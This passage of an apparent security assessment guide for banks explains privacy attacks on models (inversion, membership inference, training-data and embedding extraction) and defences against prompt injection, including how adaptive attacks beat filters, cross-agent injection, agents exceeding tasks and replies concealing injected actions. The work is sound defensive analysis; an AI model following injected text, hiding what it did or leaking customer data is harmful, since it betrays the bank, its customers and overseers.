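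None of these tests covers records that a system retrieves and puts in the prompt, which belong with the tests for prompt injection.

### Model inversion

#### How the attacker chooses a value

The attacker knows everything the model needs about a person except one attribute, and tries each possible value in turn. Fredrikson and colleagues' rule is to choose the value that best fits the known attributes, the model's output and the frequency of each value in the population. For a model that sorts people into classes, the attacker picks the value *t* that makes this product largest:

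Pr(*t*) × Pr(*y′* | *y*)

Pr(*t*) is the share of the population with the value *t*. The attacker knows the person's true outcome, *y*, and enters *t* with the other details to get the model's prediction, *y′*. Pr(*y′* | *y*) is how often the model predicts *y′* for people whose true outcome is *y*.

Suppose the attacker knows that a borrower defaulted and wants to learn the borrower's income. C returns a score, but assume that the bank reads it only as "default" or "repay", and that C predicts default for 70% of borrowers who default.

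| Income tried | Share of applicants | C's prediction | How often C predicts this for defaulters | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $40,000 | 30% | Default | 70% | 0.21 |
| $40,000 to $80,000 | 50% | Repay | 30% | 0.15 |
| Over $80,000 | 20% | Repay | 30% | 0.06 |

The attacker guesses the lowest band, although the middle one is more common. If C caught only 55% of defaulters, the products would be 0.165, 0.225 and 0.09, and the attacker would guess the middle band, just as someone without access to C would. An attacker therefore learns little from a weak model beyond how common each band is in the population.

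#### What the attacks have achieved

In 2015, after their 2014 warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked models trained on survey data. One model predicted how happy a person was in marriage, and the attack tried to infer whether that person had watched an X-rated film in the past year. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) retested the 2015 attack on this survey in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*. It almost never inferred "yes", because only about 20% of respondents had given that answer. Guessing "no" for everybody would have been right about 80% of the time without identifying a single viewer, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of these attacks.

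Mehnaz and colleagues' own attacks instead exploit the fact that a model is more likely to predict a person's outcome correctly, and with high confidence, when the query contains the true value of the hidden attribute. One version needs only the predicted class and did about as well as the version that uses confidence scores, so hiding C's decimals would not be enough to show that C is safe.

Some of their high scores are little better than simple guessing would produce. They trained a model on 35,222 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tried to infer who was married. Among the high earners, the class-only attack found 99.8% of the married people, and 86.7% of its "married" guesses were right. But 86.2% of the high earners were married. The attacker had in effect learned that high earners tend to be married, since the attack guessed "married" for all but 64 of the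 8,773 high earners and "single" for all but 62 of the 26,449 lower earners.

Some people can also be much more exposed than the average suggests. In data from a small food survey, Mehnaz and colleagues guessed people's age groups correctly 40% of the time overall, but 96% of the time for the 75 people for whom the model predicted the outcome correctly with only one age group. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) reports newer attacks on models trained on tables of personal records, in which the attacker first identifies high-risk groups and then guesses their attributes with high accuracy.

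The explanations that accompany a score can also leak information. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use model explanations, importance figures for each input can reveal a hidden attribute better than predictions alone. This can happen even when the explanation omits the sensitive attribute, because other inputs are correlated with it. For a simple linear model, an attacker who knows exactly how much each input contributed to the score could reconstruct the inputs. This matters for C because lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. A reason such as "Income too low for the amount requested" reveals far less than a list of numerical contributions, so the assessor should check whether the brokers' data feed includes such a list.

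#### Whether this is only statistics

In the census example, it is hard to say that the model leaked a person's record if an attacker can guess that person's marital status equally well whether or not the record was in the training data. Mehnaz and colleagues found their attacks equally effective on people outside the training data.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attribute inference attacks with imputation, the ordinary statistical practice of filling in missing values from known ones. Imputation needs some records of similar people but no access to the model. In one experiment, they trained a model on 50,000 hospital records and tried to identify Hispanic patients, who made up about 28% of the total. The table gives the share of correct guesses for the 100 patients about whom the attacker was most confident.

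| Similar records the attacker already has | Imputation alone | Imputation plus queries to the model | Imputation plus the model's internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained nothing by querying the model. Attackers with fewer records gained a little, though most of the gains from queries were within the margin of error. The large gains required access to the model's internal workings, which C's brokers cannot see but an employee who stole a copy of C could.

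Jayaraman and Evans also removed the roughly 39 most exposed patients from the training data and retrained the model. Of these patients, 23 remained exposed, and 11 other patients became exposed. This is strong evidence that the model was revealing general patterns in the population. In the warfarin study, by contrast, the attack did somewhat better on patients in the training data, perhaps because that model fitted those patients more closely.

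Some researchers conclude that such inference is science, not a breach of privacy. Jayaraman and Evans agree only where the patterns are already public. Where they are not, the model gives an outsider new knowledge, and the person harmed is unlikely to care which kind of inference caused the harm. This seems right for C, because the relation between income and score comes from the bank's private files. Whether the inferred income is legally protected is a separate question, which affects reporting. The main practical consequence for the assessor is that if C reveals only general patterns, deleting a borrower's file and retraining will not protect that borrower.

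#### Testing System C for inversion

As a quick first check, the tester should change only the income in a few dozen applications and see how far C's score moves. Mehnaz and colleagues consider attribute inference unrealistic for models with very many attributes, because each attribute has so little influence. If C's score barely changes, the bank can record that result and stop.

Otherwise the bank picks 1,000 borrowers from the training data and 1,000 from the files it held back, and hides their incomes. The tester gets what a dishonest employee at a brokerage would have, which is the borrower's other details, the known score and the brokers' own connection to C. A second tester guesses the same incomes using only a sample of the brokerage's past files, without C. The results might look like this:

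| Method | Correct income band |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common band for everyone | 50% |
| Using 500 past files, without C | 56% |
| Using C, borrowers in the training data | 71% |
| Using C, borrowers not in the training data | 70% |

Here C improves the guesses by about 15 percentage points, so the bank should restrict what brokers can learn from it. The one-point difference between the two groups of borrowers gives the bank no reason to think that C has memorised individual files, since chance alone could produce a gap of about four points in samples of this size. If the figures had been 85% and 70%, the bank would also need to find out why C was retaining details of particular borrowers.

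The report should also give the success rate for the 100 guesses the tester was surest of, and for groups such as self-employed applicants. The tester should attack the four-decimal feed and the rounded screen separately, and record how many queries each guess took so that the bank can set its monitoring to detect that level of querying.

### Membership inference

#### The likelihood-ratio attack

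Most models fit the records they were trained on slightly better than new ones. The simplest membership attack therefore classifies a record as training data if the model fits it unusually well. This can produce false positives, because some records are easy to fit. For example, a credit-risk model will predict a low risk of default for a borrower with a steady salary and a spotless history, whether or not it was trained on that borrower's file.

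The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced, corrects for this by estimating how the model would have treated the same record in either case. The attacker must already have the record, including its outcome, and a supply of similar records. The steps are:

1. Train many imitations of the target model, some with the record in their training data and some without it.
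2. Measure each imitation's loss on the record. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from what actually happened.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw the record and another to the losses of those that did not.
4. Query the real model and work out its loss on the record.
5. Divide the height of the first curve at that loss by the height of the second, and accuse the person if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

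Written as a formula, the ratio is:

Λ = *p*(loss | record in training) / *p*(loss | record not in training)

A borrower with a high income and no debts might still default. Imitations of C that trained on this borrower's file might put the risk of default at around 60%, while imitations that did not might put it at around 20%. If C itself returns 57%, the file was very probably in its training data. For an ordinary borrower, both sets might return about 5% and the attacker would learn nothing, so the attack mainly threatens unusual people.

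#### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a particular 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both attacks have the same average accuracy, but only the first is dangerous.

They found a similar weakness in the simple attack described above. Against an image classifier, it was right about 60% of the time overall, but among the 1% of images it was most confident about, it was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. At very low false-positive rates, their own attack identified ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

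The assessor should therefore ask for two figures. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack correctly identifies as being in it. The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the training data whom the attack wrongly identifies as being in it. The useful result is the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) argues that this measure also suits the EU's legal test of whether someone is "reasonably likely" to single a person out.

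Even a low false-positive rate can make most of an attack's positive results wrong when few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) have files in C's training data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% correctly flags 5 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 9,900. About 34% of the people it flags therefore have files in the training data.

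An attack that was 60% accurate for both members and non-members would identify 60 of the 100 members, but it would also wrongly flag 3,960 non-members. Only 1.5% of the people it flagged would be members, although a vendor might describe it as the stronger attack.

The result also depends on what the attacker already suspects. If half the people on the list had files in the training data, 98% of those flagged by the first attack would actually be in the data. An assessor should therefore consider both a former employee with a short list of likely borrowers and a stranger testing names from a telephone directory.

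#### How much a correct answer reveals

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) questions whether membership usually reveals anything more sensitive. An attacker can deduce a further attribute with certainty, such as a diagnosis or an income, only if the training data covers an entire population, in which case everyone is a member and there is no membership to infer. This is a good reason not to treat membership in C's training data as equivalent to a leaked loan file. It does not apply to a model trained only on customers in debt counselling, because membership would itself reveal that a customer is in debt counselling.

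#### Results on language models

Researchers had long struggled to infer whether a particular record was in the huge datasets used to train language models, and it was unclear whether their attacks were too weak or the task was too hard. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to run the likelihood-ratio attack properly. The largest had about a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

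The study measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen record from the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen record from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC always stayed below 0.7. It was higher when a model saw its data repeatedly, reaching 0.797 for one model after ten passes. The original training of a large language model typically involves one pass, so a vendor's general-purpose model is a poor target for this attack.

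Fine-tuning is more dangerous because it often involves several passes over a much smaller dataset. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compared a fine-tuned model with the original at the places where the fine-tuned model's first choice of word was wrong. In passages from the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model still tended to give the right word a higher probability than the original did. Their score divides the sum of the increases in the right word's probability at those places by the sum of the decreases.

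The researchers tested the attack on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that they had fine-tuned on encyclopaedia text. The attack identified 66.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 14.0% at a rate of 0.1%. At the lower rate, about 59% of the people it identified as members in the example of 10,000 people would actually be members.

The fine-tuning method made a large difference. When Ilić and colleagues adjusted all of GPT-2's parameters on news articles, they identified 82.6% of training-set members at a 1% false-positive rate. The figure fell to 1.5% when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA. A bank should therefore ask its vendor whether it fine-tuned the model and, if so, which method it used.

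The attack needs the original model and the probability of each token, and many chat products do not give users those probabilities. A customer using A's chat window probably could not run the attack, but someone at the vendor could.

#### Testing System C for membership

Unlike a real attacker, the bank knows which files it used to train C and how it trained it. Credit models are usually small enough that the bank can train a hundred imitations at modest cost. Hayes and colleagues gained almost nothing by going from 128 imitations to 256, so there is little reason to train many more.

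The number of held-back files matters more. With 1,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that one is wrongly identified as a member, and the result could change completely if the tester drew a different borrower. With 20,000 it means 20, which is a reasonable basis for an estimate. The bank should choose the held-back files at random. If it used this year's applicants as the non-members, the tester might detect only that interest rates had changed. Hayes and colleagues give the same warning about studies that separated members from non-members by date.

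Between full tests, the bank can monitor C with less work by tracking the ratio of the model's loss on new records to its loss on training records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that this ratio is closely related to the attack's success. The bank's risk managers probably calculate both losses already. If the ratio rises from 1.05 after one retraining to 1.6 after the next, the bank should repeat the full test.

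It should also look at individual borrowers. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which attacks barely beat chance on average but could identify some patients almost perfectly. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. For C, under-represented borrowers might be the only ones in a rural postcode or the few with very large loans.

### Training-data extraction

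#### Repetition and fine-tuning

A model has memorised a passage when it retains the passage itself and not just general patterns of language. In an early demonstration, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (*The Secret Sharer*, 2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on the collection. Although the model was too small to store all of the text, it completed the number when given the sentence's opening and the first few digits.

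A language model is much more likely to memorise a detail that is repeated in its fine-tuning data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested this with email addresses and phone numbers placed in the data between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the words before each detail and asked the model to supply the rest. In one experiment with Google's Gemma 2, which used the same 50 details at every level of repetition, the attacker recovered none of them when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times, 90% at ten times and 98% at fifty.

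The number of repetitions at which a model leaks details differs greatly between models. With ten repetitions, ordinary fine-tuning let the attacker recover 64% of the details from Meta's Llama 3.2 but almost none from Gemma 3. At fifty repetitions, the figure for Gemma 3 was 62%. The bank therefore cannot rely on somebody else's test to set a safe number of repetitions. The tested models were also small, with one or two billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, so larger models or full fine-tuning could produce different results.

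Customer messages often repeat the same personal details. A customer who writes to the bank 30 times may include the same phone number in every signature. Replies that quote earlier messages add more copies, and each extra training pass exposes the model to all of them again. Before fine-tuning a model on these messages, the bank can count how often each phone number, address and account number occurs. The customers whose details occur most often are most at risk of leakage.

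#### Extraction from commercial models

Large commercial models have leaked training text as well. *TRAP* notes that researchers have used prompts alone to extract verbatim training data, including contact details, from GPT-2 and a commercial chat model. More recently, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) showed that people could recover text of published books from several companies' models, though not in every case and sometimes only after a jailbreak.

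These results show that safety training does not reliably stop extraction. They are weaker evidence of how often a bank's customers would be exposed, because a famous book appears in training data many times, while a customer's complaint may appear only once. The companies have since replaced the models tested in the book study.

A tester can also mistake a model's good guess for extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a model may reproduce a passage without having memorised it, and recommends comparing training passages with similar ones that the model never saw. A could produce "Thank you for contacting us about your mortgage" without having memorised it, but it is very unlikely to produce a customer's nine-digit account number by chance.

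Tests that search only for exact copies of customer data can miss leakage. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that information may still be recoverable when a system blocks exact reproduction, and that verbatim memorisation does not necessarily predict what a model will reveal in answer to ordinary questions. A model might never repeat a customer's message word for word but still correctly explain, when asked, why that customer fell behind on a loan.

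#### Planted records and exposure

A canary is an invented record that testers plant in the training data to check later whether the model has memorised it. Part of the record is random, so the model can predict that part better than chance only if it has memorised it. For example, a canary might read like a normal customer message that ends with a random nine-digit reference number.

The testers train the model exactly as they would for real use, then calculate how probable it considers the true number and every alternative. Exposure, which Carlini and colleagues devised in *The Secret Sharer*, summarises the result:

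exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If the model ranks the true number first, exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. If the true number ranks thousandth, exposure is about 20 bits, and an attacker working down the model's list would find it on the thousandth guess. A model that had learned nothing would typically rank the number near the middle, for an exposure of about 1 bit.

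Exposure depends on the set of candidates, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also notes, so the same score can mean very different things. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities and a maximum exposure of 13.3 bits, which means that the model ranks the true PIN first. For a nine-digit number, the same score means that an attacker would need about 100,000 guesses to reach the true one. A report that gives an exposure score is therefore unusable unless it also gives the number of candidates.

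Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computing, so testers usually estimate the rank from a sample. A sample of a million can show directly that a canary ranks in roughly the top millionth, or about 20 bits. To estimate anything higher, testers have to fit a curve to the sample and extrapolate.

Google used this method on Smart Compose, an email feature that suggests how to finish sentences and was trained on millions of users' messages. Even a canary planted 10,000 times among about a billion word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, which means the model assigned it a probability about 1,000 times that of a random alternative. That was still far too low for an attacker to extract it. Canaries that appeared once showed no sign of memorisation.

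Measuring exposure gives an early warning but cannot replace attempting extraction. A number may rank first among the candidates even though the model, when generating freely, would start with a different digit. Noor and colleagues tested how well several scores predicted which details an attacker would actually recover. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.69 and a leading membership attack only 0.54. In a study by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 passages that their membership attack ranked highest were in the training data, but the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The bank therefore cannot tell from a membership result, good or bad, whether an attacker can extract customers' details.

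#### Testing a model fine-tuned on customer messages

Suppose Bank A's vendor says it wants to fine-tune the bank's language model on messages from 50,000 customers. The bank could first agree to a trial on a test copy of the model, using the same training method, settings and number of passes as the planned version.

The bank writes 400 invented messages, called canaries, each with its own random nine-digit number. The vendor adds 100 of them to the training data once, 100 five times, 100 twenty times and 100 fifty times. The bank keeps another 1,000 messages of the same kind out of training for comparison. Most of the canaries should resemble real messages, but a few should be strange, since Carlini and colleagues recommend unusual canaries for estimating the worst case.

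After training, the testers do four things:

- They calculate the exposure of each canary, if the vendor can supply token probabilities.
- They give the model the words that come before each number and ask it to continue, at least ten times per canary.
- They ask for the same information in ordinary questions, through A's real chat window and with its filters on.
- They repeat the second and third steps with the comparison messages, where any success must come from chance or a fault in the test.

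The trial might recover none of the canaries planted once or five times, 12 of the 100 planted twenty times and 61 of the 100 planted fifty times. The bank would then know that repeated details are the immediate problem, and could remove the repeats and run the trial again.

Even if the test recovers none of the 100 canaries, the true recovery rate could be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as for failed injections. If all 50,000 customers had written once, an attacker might then be able to recover the details of as many as 1,500 of them. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the bank would need to recover none of about 3,000 canaries. A short program can generate that many.

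If the vendor has already fine-tuned the model, it is too late to add canaries to the training data. Testers can still try to recover details from a selection of the real messages the vendor used, and compare the results with those for messages from the same months that the vendor did not use. They should work in a closed environment, because a successful test will display real customers' information. They should start with the customers whose details recur most often and report those results separately, because an average over all customers could hide them.

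### Text recovered from stored embeddings

Data can also leak from the index of embeddings that a retrieval system searches. Each embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that look unreadable, and a vendor may call them anonymous.

Text can often be recovered from its embeddings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short passages exactly. Their program guesses a text, computes its embedding, and revises the guess until that embedding is closer to the stored one. An attacker needs a copy of the stored embeddings and the ability to run the same embedding model, which is often public. Longer documents are harder to recover word for word, but names and amounts may still be recoverable.

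This attack does not depend on training, so the bank has to consider it for A even if the vendor never fine-tunes anything. A tester can convert a few hundred invented account records into embeddings, give a colleague only the embeddings, and count how many names and balances the colleague can recover. A bank without the skills to run this test can assume that the text is recoverable. It would then give the index the same access rules as the account records, and delete a customer's embeddings whenever it deletes the customer's file.

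## Choosing controls and checking what they leave exposed

Some controls against prompt injection make a model less likely to follow hostile text, and others limit the damage if it does. A bank should put most of its effort into limiting the damage, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten nearly all published defences that depend on a model recognising an attack. Controls against data leakage reduce what a model retains about customers, or what outsiders can learn by querying it.

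### Making the model harder to fool

A filter is usually a small second model that screens incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. A bank can add one without changing the main model, but false alarms can disrupt legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on simulated agents. Two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed text the agents needed. Invoices are hard for any filter because a genuine one contains instructions about where to send money and by when.

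Marking untrusted text takes far fewer resources. The application puts labels around outside text, or encodes it, and tells the model to treat it as data. A related method repeats the operator's request after the outside text so that the model is more likely to follow it.

Developers can also train a model to rank instructions, putting the operator's above the user's and both above anything in a retrieved document. A bank gets this protection by choosing a model trained this way. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model's final reply also concealed it. A successful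 attack on System B could likewise end with a summary saying that B had processed every invoice normally, so the bank should not use B's summaries as a check.

#### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They assumed an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and revised the text. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition. Attack success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. On a subset of cases attempted by both, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

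Ma and colleagues built a test that needs fewer resources and that others can repeat. Their attacker learns only whether an injection worked, and has six rounds to revise it for each target.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | About 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
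| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 28.0% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |

Nasr and colleagues also attacked two of these filters and did much better, with success rates of 71% against PIGuard and over 90% against ProtectAI. Their attacker could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster who only emails invoices to the bank is closer to the weaker attacker, but could become more like the stronger one by buying the vendor's product and practising on it.

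The filter results in the table come from agents running on GPT-4o mini, an old and easily fooled model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any filter added to that model would look almost perfect. A bank should ask a filter's vendor for the attack success rate with the filter switched off.

The wording of the task also affects how often attacks succeed. With no defence on GPT-4o mini, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let a document decide what to do, and at most 63.9% of the time otherwise. "Pay this invoice" at least specifies the action. If the accounts department changed B's instruction to "do whatever the supplier asks", B would be easier to attack even though its software hadn't changed.

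Filters still stop careless attackers and can alert the security team. The bank can keep a filter for those reasons, but should assume in its assessment that a determined attacker will get past it.

### Limiting permissions and outbound channels

A permission limit works outside the model, so it holds however persuasive the injected text is. For example, payment software can reject transfers to any account not on file.

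Progent, a published design of this kind, uses the user's request to determine which tools and inputs an agent needs, and blocks the rest. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o mini, it reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 52.4% to 7.7%. Across models, it lowered ordinary task completion by at most 7 percentage points, a much better trade-off than with the filters.

Many products lack such limits. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents mostly ask the user to approve actions or let another language model decide, instead of enforcing fixed rules. The bank may therefore have to set the limits in its own database and payment software, which takes continuing work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new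 capability.

Closing outbound channels, for example by limiting System A's chat window to plain text, protects information in the same way. FINRA also recommends data-loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data leaving the firm. This software is a useful second layer, but it may miss an account number that the model has spelled out in words.

Permission limits do not stop harmful use of an action they allow. B must be able to draft payments, so the bank must also control where each payment's details come from.

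### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads. It develops an idea that Willison described in 2023. Applied to an invoice, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model receives the bank's request and a description of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
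2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and stores the text where the privileged model cannot read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the values the program needs, such as the amount and the invoice number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source, and passes the label on to anything calculated from it.
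5. Before using a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against the bank's policy. The policy might require that an account number come from the verified supplier file.
6. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the action or asks a person.

An instruction hidden in the invoice could still make the quarantined model return a false amount. But it could not add a step to the program, and an account number taken from the invoice would fail the check.

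Both the fixed program and the policy check are necessary. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted AgentDojo's 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool that the program for that task would never use, so the fixed program alone should normally defeat it. In the other 47, the program could already contain everything the attacker needed. B is always in that position because every program it runs ends in a payment, so it relies mainly on the policy on account numbers to stop attacks.

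#### What CaMeL costs

When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. A more flexible design that *SecureClaw* proposes completed 59, though a small share of the attacks succeeded.

Estimates of CaMeL's effect on task completion differ widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites an early completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% with the policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL lowered completion of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

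Part of the variation comes from the models and the tasks. Preparation also matters, because the privileged model needs a description of the format of every tool's results before it receives any, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to write those descriptions first. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the privileged model commits to a program before anyone has read the data. If an "invoice" turned out to be a credit note, an ordinary agent could adapt, but CaMeL could do so only if its program already allowed for credit notes.

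CaMeL also requires more computation. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that one version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Extra checks on what the screen showed raised this to 6.57 times, and an attack that altered the image still got past them.

#### What CaMeL leaves exposed

The protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. The first agent put text from a database into its request to another, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed private data to an outsider. In their larger test, running CaMeL on each agent cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. Sending instructions and data through separate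 channels reduced the rate to zero. A bank whose vendor splits B into several agents should ask how they pass text to one another.

The interpreter can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter lost track of a value's source and treated untrusted text as trusted. They wrote an alternative and proved its core guarantees mathematically, using a computer to check the proofs. It withstood attack in all but two of 1,296 runs and completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy on.

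In both of those failures, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, but the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. CaMeL's developers consider this case outside what their design can prevent. If the operator tells a system to obey a document, tracking the document's source cannot show whether its contents are genuine. For B, the bank should therefore never let an invoice determine which account is paid.

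B may not need CaMeL. Its job hardly varies, so a programmer can write the steps once in ordinary code and use a language model only to read the supplier's name, invoice number and amount. This keeps the separation and removes the planning model, along with most of its failures. Unusual invoices would go to a clerk.

### Human approval

Many firms rely on a person to approve what an agent proposes, but people approve many actions they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, from simulated agents. Four groups of volunteers saw different amounts of information. The paper's main example is an agent that reconciles supplier invoices.

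| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

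More information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the margin of error includes no effect. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. If injections made B draft ten false payments a year, these rates suggest that a clerk would approve between two and six. A real clerk may do worse, since nearly every payment they see is genuine.

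#### What happens under volume

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying attention to what they approve after many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Hyrax, a software website, describes a test that provides stronger evidence. People stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated reviewer stopped 89%. People stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

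Anthropic has a commercial interest in automated review, and the commands came from programming, not payments. However, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described growing less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. Attackers could exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

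*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that standing rules written by users did not improve protection. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent that sometimes exceeded its task. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the excess actions, while those who first wrote rules for categories such as spending or deleting blocked about 40%. The rule writers had mostly chosen "ask me", then approved the actions when asked. This is a reason for the bank's security team to set firm limits centrally instead of leaving them to each clerk.

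#### Using approval where it can work

If the bank receives 400 invoices a day, careful review at 33 seconds each would take about 3.7 hours, and the clerk would be tired well before the end. The *Singapore Consensus* reports Microsoft's argument that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. This is compatible with the OCC's framework for examiners, which, according to Morrison Foerster, allows a bank to match human involvement to the volume, consequences and reversibility of the work.

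For B, ordinary software could approve invoices that match a purchase order and are payable to a verified account, and refer perhaps 15 a day to the clerk. The screen should show the account on the invoice beside the account on file, which one the payment would use, and why the software referred the invoice. Rules based only on amount would be weak, because a fraudster could stay just below the threshold. The bank should also add a few fake payments to the clerk's queue during tests and record how many the clerk catches.

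### Reducing what a model reveals about customers

#### Leaving data out and removing duplicates

Leaving customer records out of training is the surest protection against memorisation. System A usually doesn't need them in training, because it retrieves a customer's record when the customer asks. The bank can then control who sees the record and delete it at once. Without customer records in training, the model may not learn the bank's product names or customers' usual phrasing, though examples written by staff can teach it much of that.

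A vendor that does need real messages should first remove names, numbers and repeated text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee and colleagues found that models trained without duplicates reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy. For a bank, the vendor has to remove both duplicate messages and details that recur across different messages.

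FINRA advises firms to keep data no longer than business and regulatory needs require. Deleting data on this schedule also limits training, because a vendor cannot fine-tune a later model on chats it has already deleted.

#### Coarser outputs and refusals

If System C returned a risk band instead of a score to four decimal places, each query would reveal less, but an attacker could send more queries. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues changed a record little by little and noted when the model's prediction flipped. They did about as well as attackers who could see confidence scores. Mehnaz and colleagues carried out an inversion attack using only the predicted class, which showed that hiding the decimals does not make a model safe from inversion.

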